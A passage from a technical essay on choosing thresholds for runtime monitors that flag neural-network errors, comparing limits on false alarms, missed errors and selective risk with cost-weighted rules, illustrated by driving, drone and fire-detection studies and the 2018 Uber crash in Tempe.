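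| Rule | Threshold | False alarms (of 9,800) | Missed errors (of 200) | Errors among accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on at most 5% of correct predictions | 1.645 | 490 | 72 | 0.8% |
| Highest F1 | 2.25 | 120 | 120 | 1.2% |
| Highest geometric mean | 1 | 1,555 | 32 | 0.4% |
| At most 5% of errors missed | 0.355 | 3,540 | 10 | 0.2% |
| At most 1% errors among accepted predictions | 1.95 | 250 | 96 | 1.0% |

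### Limiting false alarms

The most common rule sets the uncertainty threshold using only correct predictions, so that the monitor accepts, say, 95% of them. Weiss and Tonella recommend this approach because the network's errors in operation may differ from those in the selection data. Correct predictions are also plentiful. Bomatter and colleagues also set their detector's false-alarm rate from familiar images alone. They note that a poorly trained generative model would cause more misses without affecting the false-alarm rate.

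Suppose the engineer has 99 correct predictions. Their sorted uncertainty values create 100 gaps: one below the smallest value, one above the largest, and 98 between neighbours. A new correct prediction is equally likely to fall into any of these gaps. Five of them lie above the 95th smallest value, so a threshold at that value gives a false-alarm probability of 5%. For n examples and a limit α, the threshold is the value at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

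This argument, known as conformal prediction, works for a distribution of any shape, but it requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 old values and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but a change in the weather can violate this condition. The figure of 5% is exact when no two values are tied.

The "+ 1" matters in small samples. With 20 examples, the rule selects the 20th smallest value, and the false-alarm probability is 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The uncorrected 95% quantile is the 19th value, which leaves two of the 21 gaps above it and gives a probability of 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses the uncorrected quantile and so describes its error level as approximate.

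Even with the correction, the 5% is an average over all sets of 99 examples that the engineer might have collected. One set may contain unusually low values and produce a threshold that is too low. The chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% is about 44%.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated this problem in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, using the same two distributions as the clear-weather example, N(0,1) and N(2,1). They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each and, for each one, chose the lowest threshold that kept the observed false-alarm rate at or below 5%. The true false-alarm rate was below 5% for only about half of these thresholds, and cross-validation did no better.

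Their remedy is to use a higher rank. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of n values, the probability that the true false-alarm rate exceeds α is at most

Σ_{j=k}^{n} C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The engineer takes the smallest k for which this sum is at most δ, the acceptable chance of a bad threshold. With 99 examples and both α and δ at 5%, k is 98, so the threshold is the second-largest value. In the clear-weather example, it would typically be near 2.1, and the monitor would miss more than half of the errors. This stronger guarantee requires independent draws from the same distribution, whereas the average guarantee requires only exchangeability.

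A limit on false alarms is a poor measure of how useful a monitor is. Weiss and Tonella set thresholds on the largest softmax output to give a false-alarm rate of about 1%. For a network that recognises traffic signs, accuracy was 81% on all images and 90% on those the monitor accepted, which made up 89% of the total. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose only from 82% to 83%, with 97% of images accepted. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the monitor missed about half of the errors on traffic signs and about nine in ten on CIFAR-10. Weiss and Tonella therefore want engineers to report both the accuracy on accepted inputs and the share of inputs accepted.

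### Rules that balance the two errors

Some engineers choose the threshold that gives the best value of a combined score. The F1 score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the errors caught, FP the false alarms and FN the missed errors. It is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of errors caught. In the clear-weather example, F1 peaks at about 0.40 with a threshold of 2.25, where the monitor catches 80 errors, misses 120 and raises 120 false alarms. The best threshold depends on how common errors are. If 2,000 of the 10,000 predictions were wrong and both distributions stayed the same, it would fall to about 1.4.

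The geometric mean does not depend on the base rate. It is the square root of the share of errors caught (recall) times the share of correct predictions accepted (specificity). In the example, it is highest at a threshold of 1, where both shares are 84%. But maximizing it would give that threshold even for an application that could not tolerate 1,555 false alarms or 32 missed errors.

Neither score limits either error rate, and both require labelled errors. Weiss and Tonella reject F1 because the labelled errors may be unrepresentative. Their objection also applies to any method that limits misses, but such a method does guarantee its limit if the labelled errors are representative.

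*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares the F1 rule with a conformal limit on misses. One of the monitors in the study uses images from a simulated car to detect when the car has reached its goal, rather than to detect prediction errors. With the F1 threshold, the monitor recognised 83% of the relevant frames, and 87% of its detections were correct. The conformal threshold raised recall to 93% and lowered precision to 79%. For another event, entering the zone around an obstacle, the F1 threshold recognised 94% of the frames and the conformal threshold 92%. The F1 rule can therefore produce few misses, but it does not guarantee this in advance.

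### Limiting missed errors

To limit misses, the engineer applies the same argument to known wrong predictions. Suppose there are 99 of them, sorted by uncertainty value. A new wrong prediction is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 gaps, and five gaps lie below the 5th smallest value. With the threshold at that value, the monitor has a 5% chance of accepting a new wrong prediction. In general, for a target miss rate α and n known wrong predictions, the threshold is the value at rank α(n + 1), rounded down. The engineer doesn't use the correct predictions to choose the threshold, so the false-alarm rate can be anything from 0 to 100%.

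With fewer than 19 known errors, the rank for a 5% miss limit rounds down to zero, and the monitor must reject everything. Luo and colleagues show that any rule using only the order of the scores, with n known unsafe cases and a miss limit of ε, must raise false alarms on at least 1 − (n + 1)ε of the safe cases. With nine unsafe cases and a 5% limit, that is at least half of the safe cases. They recommend about 30 unsafe cases for a 5% limit.

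They tested their method on a system that predicts where surrounding road users will move and warns the driver if one is likely to come too close. Most of their experiments used only about 50 unsafe examples to set the threshold. The miss rate stayed within its limit, and in many set-ups the false-alarm rate was below 1%. The small sample was enough to control misses, but the low false-alarm rate also required a good predictor.

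Sandireddy's fire detectors show how the tradeoff changes as the limit on the miss rate becomes stricter. The detectors draw boxes around fire and smoke, and the system must decide whether to raise an alarm for each image. A miss is an image with fire or smoke that triggers no alarm. Sandireddy compared three ways of combining the boxes' confidence scores into one score for the image. For each test, Sandireddy split 4,306 test images in half 200 times, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. The average miss rate was at or just below the limit in all 18 combinations of detector, scoring rule and limit.

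| Limit on missed fire and smoke images | False alarms on other images |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| 5% | 1.2% to 3.0% |
| 1% | 6.7% to 21.9% |

All of these detectors had an AUROC of at least 0.99, yet meeting the 1% miss limit caused many false alarms. Some of the missed images contained a tiny fire on the horizon or a faint plume, and the detector drew no box there even with its minimum confidence set to 0.001. Those images score zero, so the system can catch them only by raising an alarm on every image. Calibration also confirmed that no single threshold would suit both detectors. When each image's score was its highest box confidence, a 5% miss limit required a median threshold of 0.277 for one detector and 0.420 for the other.

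This guarantee assumes that new errors are exchangeable with the known ones, a similarity that Weiss and Tonella doubt. An engineer who limits false alarms instead avoids that assumption but gives up control over misses.

### Limiting errors among accepted predictions

A user who sees only the accepted predictions may care most about what share of them is wrong. Selective classification limits this share, called the selective risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the problem. The engineer can fix the highest acceptable risk and maximise coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise risk.

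A monitor can have a low selective risk and still have a high miss rate. In the clear-weather example, a threshold of 1.95 keeps errors among accepted predictions to 1%, but the monitor still misses 96 of the 200 errors. A 2% limit would need no monitor, because the network is already right 98% of the time. A limit on selective risk therefore suits a user who needs reliable answers overall better than one who needs to catch a particular dangerous mistake.

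The gap argument does not apply directly, because selective risk depends on both correct and wrong predictions. The usual method is to count errors among accepted examples and compute an upper bound on the true error rate. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate at which the probability of seeing as few errors as were observed, or fewer, is only δ. If 5 of 1,000 accepted predictions are wrong, the observed rate is 0.5%, but the bound at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) is about 1.05%, so the threshold fails a 1% limit. With 4 errors, the bound would be about 0.91%, and the threshold would pass.

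Testing many thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search, which needs only 13 tests for 5,000 selection examples, and divide the permitted failure probability δ by 13. They applied the method to a CIFAR-10 network that classified 93.5% of images correctly, with δ = 0.1%. With the error rate on accepted images limited to 1%, the monitor accepted 79% of the test images, and 0.92% of those were wrong. It accepted 85% with a 2% limit and 96% with a 5% limit.

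*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general method. For each candidate threshold, the engineer uses the selection data to compute a p-value for the null hypothesis that the threshold's true risk exceeds α. A small p-value is evidence that the true risk is at most α. The method returns every threshold that passes, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of them have a risk of at most α. The engineer can then choose the one with the highest coverage.

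The simplest correction for lucky passes, Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of thresholds, so each threshold needs more examples as that number grows. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, a single threshold can pass with 299 error-free examples, but each of 100 candidate thresholds would need 757.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this penalty. The engineer orders the thresholds in advance, usually starting with the one that accepts the fewest predictions. Each test uses the full δ, and testing stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can be accepted only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

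Learn then Test also works when the risk, like selective risk, can both rise and fall as the threshold changes. It can handle several limits at once, but sometimes no threshold meets them all. In the clear-weather example, no threshold keeps both false alarms and misses to at most 5%, so if the engineer asked for both, the method would return no threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. Its guarantee requires the selection data to be drawn independently from the distribution that the monitor will encounter. The candidate thresholds, and their order if the test uses one, must also be fixed before anyone looks at those data.

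### What an average can hide

These guarantees cover error rates over many predictions, not the probability that a particular prediction is wrong. A 5% miss limit, for example, does not mean that an accepted prediction has a 5% chance of being wrong. In the clear-weather example, the monitor with a threshold of 0.355 accepts every wrong prediction with a lower uncertainty value, however dangerous the mistake.

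The misses may also fall mainly in one group. With misses limited to 5% overall, Sandireddy's detectors caught over 99% of images with both fire and smoke but only about 91% to 92% of those with smoke alone. Better results on the easier images offset the extra misses. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so a system that met its overall limit could still perform worst when an early warning would be most valuable.

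Failures can also cluster in time. Under exchangeability, each new unsafe situation has a low probability of going without a warning, but one missed warning may make the next more likely. Luo and colleagues consider this acceptable for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. In two driving datasets, they found no strong correlation between failures, but the guarantee does not rule one out.

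It also matters whether the error rate is fixed per image or per run. For a car that processes ten images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate per image could mean up to 1,800 false alarms an hour. For this reason, some methods limit the chance of any false alarm during an entire run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* does this for robots, using a threshold that changes over time and is calibrated only on successful runs. If new successful runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, at most a share α of them will trigger an alarm.

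*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) also limits false alarms. It monitors a learned function meant to certify that a system will stay safe. If the certificate is valid, the probability of any alarm during an episode is at most α, and engineers can make the limit stricter for the early steps. Kapoor and colleagues limit misses instead, guaranteeing with probability at least 1 − α that the monitor detects every relevant frame in a new run. Their guarantee counts each run as one example, so collecting more frames from the same drive does not add examples.

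### The price in data

Strict limits require many examples even if the monitor makes no mistakes in testing. Suppose its true miss rate is r. The probability that it catches all of n independent errors is (1 − r)^n. To show with 95% confidence that r is below 1%, the engineer needs enough errors for this probability to fall to 5% at r = 1%:

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.99)

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most 1% of errors, we need to test it on at least 299 errors, and it must catch them all. If it misses one, the minimum rises to 473. For a limit of 0.1%, the minimum is 2,995 errors with none missed. The two minimums for no misses match the minimum sample size that Tong and colleagues derive for their threshold rule.

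The same number of examples requires far more labelled images for misses than for false alarms. In the clear-weather example, 98% of predictions are correct, so about 305 labelled images would supply 299 correct predictions. Only 2% are wrong, so collecting 299 errors would take about 15,000 labelled images, and collecting 2,995 would take about 150,000. Errors are even harder to collect from a more accurate network.

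A test with no failures can therefore seem stronger evidence than it is. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports zero false alarms in 100 normal driving scenarios, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 3.6% on the true rate. That bound comes from a two-sided interval, and the one-sided formula above gives 3.0%. In difficult scenarios, the same monitor caught 29 of 31 failures, an observed miss rate of 6.5%, but the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound is about 19%.

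A good monitor may also fail to qualify for the guarantee. Suppose its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%. Its chance of catching all 299 errors is only 22%, so the engineer would probably have to collect more data or choose a lower threshold and accept more false alarms.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for selective classification. It defines the availability of a certificate as the probability that a monitor will pass its test. The monitor must meet a limit separately for each group of predictions, such as those for each software tool a language model can call or for each group of patients. This addresses the weakness that Sandireddy found with smoke, but each group needs enough examples of its own.

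The calculation starts with the Clopper–Pearson test. For a given number of accepted examples, it finds the largest number of errors that would still pass, then computes the probability that the monitor makes no more errors than that. Suppose the limit is 10% errors among accepted predictions, the true rate is 5%, and the certificates must all be valid with 95% confidence. A single group then needs 179 accepted examples, of which at most 11 can be wrong, for an 80% chance of passing.

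| Groups | True error rate | Accepted examples needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

The number of examples needed per group grows slowly as groups are added. With 50 groups, Priye and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability by 50, so each group needs about two and a half times as many examples as a single group would, for a total of 22,500. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the limit, the test has to distinguish two rates that are one percentage point apart instead of five, and the total rises to about 670,000.

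The guarantee requires a fresh certification sample of independent examples collected under the conditions of use. The engineer must fix the uncertainty measure, the groups and the order of the candidate thresholds before drawing the sample. Then, with 95% confidence, every group that receives a certificate has a true error rate within the limit. Groups without a certificate get no automatic decisions.

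Merging groups is one way to save data. In simulations with known error rates, the monitor could accept a larger share of predictions under a certificate with the best merging than with a simple method that gave the merged groups similar numbers of examples. The average gain was 15.7 percentage points. When Priye and colleagues estimated the error rates from data, the gain fell to 0.5 points. It rose to 6.0 points when they used one part of the planning data to propose groupings and another to choose among them. Compared with random groupings, though, the average advantage was only 2.1 points, and the median was zero.

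Merging also loses some of the detail that separate limits were meant to provide. In tests with requests to a virtual assistant, Priye and colleagues prohibited merging requests from different scenarios to keep the groups meaningful, and coverage fell by 17 to 25 percentage points. The network itself can also be the obstacle. For a language model that calls software tools, the monitor could accept all calls when the error limit was 30%, but almost none when it was 10%.

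## The case for weighing errors by their cost

At a threshold of 1.645, the monitor in the clear-weather example misses 72 of the network's 200 errors, or 36%. This miss rate is the same whichever kind of errors they are, but the consequences differ. If all 72 are vehicles that the network mistook for pedestrians, the car makes some needless stops. If they are pedestrians that the network mistook for vehicles, the car slows only slightly in front of 72 people.

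Supporters of a third view conclude that an engineer can't interpret an error rate without knowing how misses and false alarms affect the whole system. A statistical guarantee can keep misses below 5%, but it gives no reason for choosing 5% instead of 1% or 20%. On this view, the reason has to come from the harm that each kind of error causes, and an estimate of that harm determines the threshold.

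### From costs to a threshold

Let c_M be the cost of a miss and c_F the cost of a false alarm. The costs can be in money, delay or risk of injury, as long as both are in the same unit. Suppose that correct decisions by the monitor cost nothing, and that a prediction with a certain uncertainty value has a probability p of being wrong. Accepting it costs p × c_M on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − p) × c_F. Rejection is cheaper when p × c_M is greater than (1 − p) × c_F, which rearranges to

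p > c_F / (c_F + c_M)

The alarm threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever the probability of error exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. It should therefore raise an alarm even for a prediction that has a 98% chance of being right.

To turn this into a threshold on the uncertainty value, the engineer needs to know how p depends on u. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of an error are the overall odds, π / (1 − π), times the likelihood ratio, which is the density of wrong predictions at u divided by the density of correct ones. The monitor should raise an alarm when

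f_wrong(u) / f_correct(u) > (c_F / c_M) × (1 − π) / π

In the clear-weather example, the likelihood ratio is exp(2u − 2) and there are 49 correct predictions for each wrong one. With a cost ratio of 100, the right-hand side is 0.49, and the threshold is 1 + ln(0.49)/2, or about 0.64.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Alarm if the probability of error exceeds | Threshold | False alarms (of 9,800) | Missed errors (of 200) |
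|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.946 | 16 | 166 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.795 | 356 | 84 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.643 | 2,548 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −0.508 | 6,804 | 1 |

With a cost ratio of 100, the monitor rejects 26% of correct predictions and misses 9% of errors. With a ratio of 10, it rejects 4% and misses 42%.

The formula can also be used to find the cost ratio that a threshold implies, because each threshold in the example gives the lowest cost at exactly one ratio. The 5% limit on false alarms, which gave a threshold of 1.645, is the best choice if a miss costs 13.5 times as much as a false alarm. The 5% limit on misses, which gave 0.355, is the best choice if a miss costs 178 times as much. An engineer who sets a limit on either error rate therefore also sets the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, perhaps without noticing.

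That weighting can be badly wrong. If a false alarm counts as one unit and a miss counts as 10, the 200 errors add up to 2,000 units without a monitor. With the monitor that misses only 5% of errors, the total is 3,640 units, 100 from the 10 misses and 3,540 from false alarms. The car would be better off without that monitor.

The threshold also depends on how common errors are. If a better network made 20 errors in 10,000 predictions and the two distributions stayed the same, the threshold for a cost ratio of 100 would rise from 0.64 to about 1.80. A tenfold drop in errors raises the threshold almost exactly as much as a tenfold drop in the cost of a miss.

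An engineer who applies the rule directly to a network's outputs needs those outputs to be calibrated, at least near the cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability is unnecessary. If the cut-off for accepting a prediction is 0.8, it doesn't matter whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A simpler method is to compute the total cost on the selection data at each possible threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest total. This method uses only the order of the uncertainty values, but the selection data must contain a realistic proportion of errors, or the engineer must reweight the data.

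### Chow's rule

The best-known cost-based rule dates from 1970, when Chow considered a classifier that may decline to answer. He assigned a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right answer, and c to every rejection, whether or not the rejected answer was right. If a prediction has probability p of being wrong, accepting it carries an average penalty of p and rejecting it carries a penalty of c, so the classifier should reject when p is at least c. Equivalently, it should reject when the largest class probability is at most 1 − c.

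The camera image from the first example had a largest output of 0.705. If that were a true probability, Chow's rule would reject the prediction for any c up to 0.295. With two classes, the rule rejects at c = 0.2 whenever the probability of the first class lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and it never rejects when c is above 0.5, because the more likely class is wrong with probability at most 0.5.

Chow's rule differs from the earlier one in what it charges for rejecting a wrong prediction. If that costs c_R, the monitor should raise an alarm when

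p > c_F / (c_F + c_M − c_R)

Setting c_R to zero gives the first rule. Setting it equal to c_F gives a cut-off of c_F / c_M, which is Chow's rule with c as the cost of a rejection relative to an error. When a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the two cut-offs are 0.99% and 1%, and the thresholds in the example differ by only 0.005. The cut-offs move apart as the costs become similar. If a rejection costs as much as a miss, the first rule rejects predictions that are more likely wrong than right, while under Chow's rule rejecting a prediction never lowers the expected cost.

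Chow's version suits a diagnostic system that passes rejected images to a doctor, who spends the same time on each image whether the network was right or wrong. The first version suits an emergency brake, since the brake is meant to stop for a pedestrian whom the network mistook for a vehicle.

Different rejections can have different costs. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for a two-class problem in which the cost of a rejection depends on the true class. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the cost is a function c(x) of the input. For a car, c(x) could be higher on a motorway, where a sudden stop is more dangerous than in a car park.

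### Uncertainty as a fault detector

Safety engineers had methods for weighing failures by their consequences long before cars used neural networks. In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020) argue that uncertainty measures should fit into those methods. At the time, researchers often justified their measures by saying that safety-critical systems needed them, without explaining how an engineer would use them.

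They start from the premise that only a whole system can be safe or unsafe. A neural network is a small part of a car, and whether its mistakes matter depends on the rest of the car. Under ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles, engineers begin with a hazard analysis of the vehicle. They use it to derive safety goals, each with an integrity level from A (lowest) to D (highest) that determines how rigorously they must work. They then break the goals down into requirements for individual parts, and they consider the neural network only at that stage.

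If engineers cannot make a part reliable enough by design, they add a mechanism that detects its failures during operation and reacts to them. They list the possible faults, design a way to detect each one, and decide how the system should respond. Aravantinos and Schlicht place uncertainty in the detection step. The list of faults has to be specific. "False negative" is too broad, because overlooking a pedestrian and overlooking a bicycle may have different consequences. Mistaking a car for a pedestrian is a separate fault from mistaking a pedestrian for a car, and an error of 5° in an object's direction may need a different integrity level from an error of 10°.

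The engineer then measures diagnostic coverage, ISO 26262's term for how many of the faults the mechanism detects, which is different from a monitor's coverage. Aravantinos and Schlicht prefer this to checking whether the uncertainty number itself is realistic, which they consider very hard. Nobody can label an image with its true uncertainty. A statistician could repeat an experiment and look at the spread of results, but a network returns the same answer each time it receives the same image. Dropout and ensembles produce a spread artificially, but that spread comes from the networks themselves, so it doesn't guarantee that the uncertainty is realistic. A fault, however, either occurs or does not, so the engineer can set a threshold, run the monitor on a test set and count the faults it detects.

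As with the missed smoke images, a good overall figure can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose that 20 of the 200 errors in clear weather are pedestrians mistaken for vehicles, the most dangerous fault. A monitor that catches 126 of the other 180 errors but only 2 of these 20 catches 64% of errors overall, while its diagnostic coverage for the most dangerous fault is 10%.

One difficulty is that engineers usually reserve such mechanisms for random failures, such as those of worn hardware. Software fails systematically, making the same mistake whenever it gets the same input, and engineers are expected to fix the mistake rather than estimate how often it occurs. Aravantinos and Schlicht reply that a deep network behaves in some ways like hardware. Its answer may change if a pedestrian in an image moves slightly, and engineers can't predict when this will happen.

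A monitor that rejects everything detects every fault, so diagnostic coverage alone is not enough to choose a threshold. The engineer also has to count the false alarms and decide how serious they are.

### What the standards require

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken camera or a programming mistake. But a camera and a network can both work as designed and still fail to recognise a pedestrian in fog. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers and deals instead with hazards that come from inadequate specification or performance. It calls for the absence of unreasonable risk from these hazards. Its later chapters cover the risk that remains after testing, recommendations on whether to release the system, and problems that appear in operation.

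ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in series-production vehicles and focuses on machine learning. It describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The final draft has sections on classifying errors by their effect on safety, the role of numerical targets, and the design of metrics and thresholds. ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 as due for revision.

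All three standards set their goals for the vehicle. This supports the cost-based view, since a manufacturer cannot show that a 5% miss rate is acceptable without showing what the misses do on the road. However, "unreasonable risk" is a judgement and does not supply values for c_M and c_F.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose measuring a monitor by its effects on the system. They give each prediction two scores, one for how safe the system is afterwards and one for how well it carries out its task. They then compare the network alone, the network with its monitor, and an ideal network that is always right. They summarise the comparison with three averages over a test set.

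- Safety gain is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety score of the ideal network minus the score with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the task score without the monitor minus the score with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the network alone, so the monitor should convert as much of that hazard as possible into safety gain while keeping the availability cost tolerable.

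In the simplest case, every miss reduces the safety score by 1 and every false alarm reduces the task score by 1. With a threshold of 1.645, the clear-weather monitor catches 128 errors, misses 72 and raises 490 false alarms in 10,000 predictions. Its safety gain is therefore 0.0128, its residual hazard 0.0072 and its availability cost 0.049. The average cost per prediction is c_M times the residual hazard plus c_F times the availability cost. The three metrics provide more information than ordinary error rates only when the scores reflect what happens to the system.

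In one experiment, Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with an emergency brake in a scene where a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sensor defects. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if a detected object appeared too suddenly.

| What the scores measure | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
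|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors, and only 6.5% of frames were false alarms. These frame-by-frame figures don't show how the monitor affected driving. It prevented half of the collisions but cut driving time by 80%. A single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so a few false alarms were enough to cut most runs short. A real car could drive on after a false alarm, which would make the loss smaller.

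How serious a false alarm is therefore depends on what the system does in response. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) tested a much milder response in simulated lane keeping and cruise control. The method estimates a range of positions the car might be in, then steers and brakes as if the riskiest one were true. With the original perception system, 45 of 54 scenarios ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of those safe, and the car took on average only 2.8% longer to finish those 33 than with perfect perception. In the other 12, the true position fell outside the estimated range. The method doesn't apply a threshold to a confidence value, but the results show that caution can cause much less delay when the car doesn't have to stop.

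*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the three metrics to test another driving monitor, and Dario and colleagues apply them to runway detection. Without a monitor, the runway detector made errors on about 20% of images. Running all their monitors together caught about half of those errors, with an availability cost of about 0.3, so the monitors rejected roughly three good images for each bad one they caught. By the cost rule, running all the monitors is better than running none only if a missed error does more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed error may well do that much harm when an aircraft is about to land, but losing guidance on 30% of images may also create new risks for the pilot.

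### How false alarms endanger people

The false alarms discussed so far have led to lost time, money or driving distance, but false alarms can also cause injuries. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Guerin and colleagues found a less obvious case in drones that can no longer determine their position and must land in a city. The network proposes landing areas, and the monitor rejects those that appear to contain a road or a building. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

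The monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195 when scored on whether it recognised unsafe areas. The safety gain fell to 0.108, with a residual hazard of 0.212, when the score was based on where the drone finally landed. The first test ignored false alarms, but in the second, rejecting a good landing area could leave the drone with no safe option. On some images, the landing was more dangerous with the monitor than without it. Guerin and colleagues note that selective risk, the error rate among accepted predictions, cannot measure this kind of harm.

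False alarms can also lead people to ignore alarms, and the lower threshold is better only if people keep responding. In the clear-weather example with a cost ratio of 100, only about one alarm in 15 is right. If a safety driver grows tired of the false alarms and ignores half of all alarms, about 109 of the 200 errors go uncorrected, compared with 84 if the threshold were 1.795 and the driver responded to every alarm.

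Designers may also respond to false alarms by delaying or disabling a safety function. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group did this before one of its test vehicles struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

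The vehicle's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then did nothing for one second, because Uber had programmed that delay before emergency braking to let the system check the hazard or the human operator take over. At about 43 miles an hour, the car covers roughly 19 metres in a second.

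Uber told investigators that it had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the system calculated that it could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit. It was not designed to brake hard only to reduce the force of a collision, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

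The delay depended on how hard the car would have to brake, not on an uncertainty value, so this was not a confidence monitor. The NTSB identified the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the delay, as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone had distracted her. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable, since false alarms are normal in a system under development, but it found that withholding braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk.

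A missed emergency does little harm if an attentive person corrects it, and Uber relied on the operator to do so. But while the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving, for technical reasons including radar interference. In simulations that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. With neither safeguard working, a miss did far more harm than the design allowed for. Uber later kept Volvo's systems active and gradually removed the delay.

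### When nobody knows the costs

Geifman and El-Yaniv raise the usual objection, that engineers often don't know the costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) makes the same objection to most cost-based methods, and adds that Chow's rule also needs exact probabilities, which are never available in practice. The frequency of errors is uncertain too, and it affects the threshold as much as the costs do. Even Guerin and colleagues concede that their scores are almost impossible to compute exactly, because nobody can predict everything that will follow from a prediction, so engineers have to approximate them with simulations or simple rules.

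There is also an ethical objection. In *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation*, which studies networks that assign a class to each pixel of a street scene, Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues (2020) consider it common sense that some confusions are worse than others, but warn that putting explicit numbers on them may raise ethical problems. These numbers can change the system's answer. Suppose that mistaking a pedestrian for a vehicle costs 10 and every other confusion costs 1. For the camera image with outputs of 0.705 (vehicle), 0.260 (pedestrian) and 0.035, answering "vehicle" has an expected cost of 2.635 and answering "pedestrian" has an expected cost of 0.740. The system should therefore treat the object as a pedestrian, although the network's output for "vehicle" is much higher.

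Rottmann and colleagues suggest avoiding the choice of costs by making each one inversely proportional to how common the true class is. In their tests, this rule missed far fewer people than the standard one, but it also marked people in more areas where there were none. Rarity is a poor substitute for harm, though, since the rule would give a high cost to missing any rare object, even when missing it would do no harm. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* proposes limiting the share of rejections in each class instead. That removes the costs from the calculation, but someone still has to choose the limits, and those limits imply costs.

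The main reply to both objections is that any threshold trades some number of false alarms for each miss, even if nobody states the ratio. If preventing a miss justified any number of false alarms, the monitor would have to reject everything and the car would never move. Stating the ratio at least allows regulators, passengers and other engineers to dispute it.

A second reply is that a rough estimate may be good enough. Suppose an engineer assumes a cost ratio of 100 in the clear-weather example and sets the threshold at 0.643. The table shows what happens if the true ratio is different, again counting each false alarm as one unit.

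| True cost of a miss | Cost with the threshold at 0.643 | Lowest possible cost | Cost without a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,720 | 1,190 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 3,420 | 3,140 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 4,300 | 4,300 | 20,000 |
| 200 | 6,050 | 5,530 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 20,040 | 8,020 | 200,000 |

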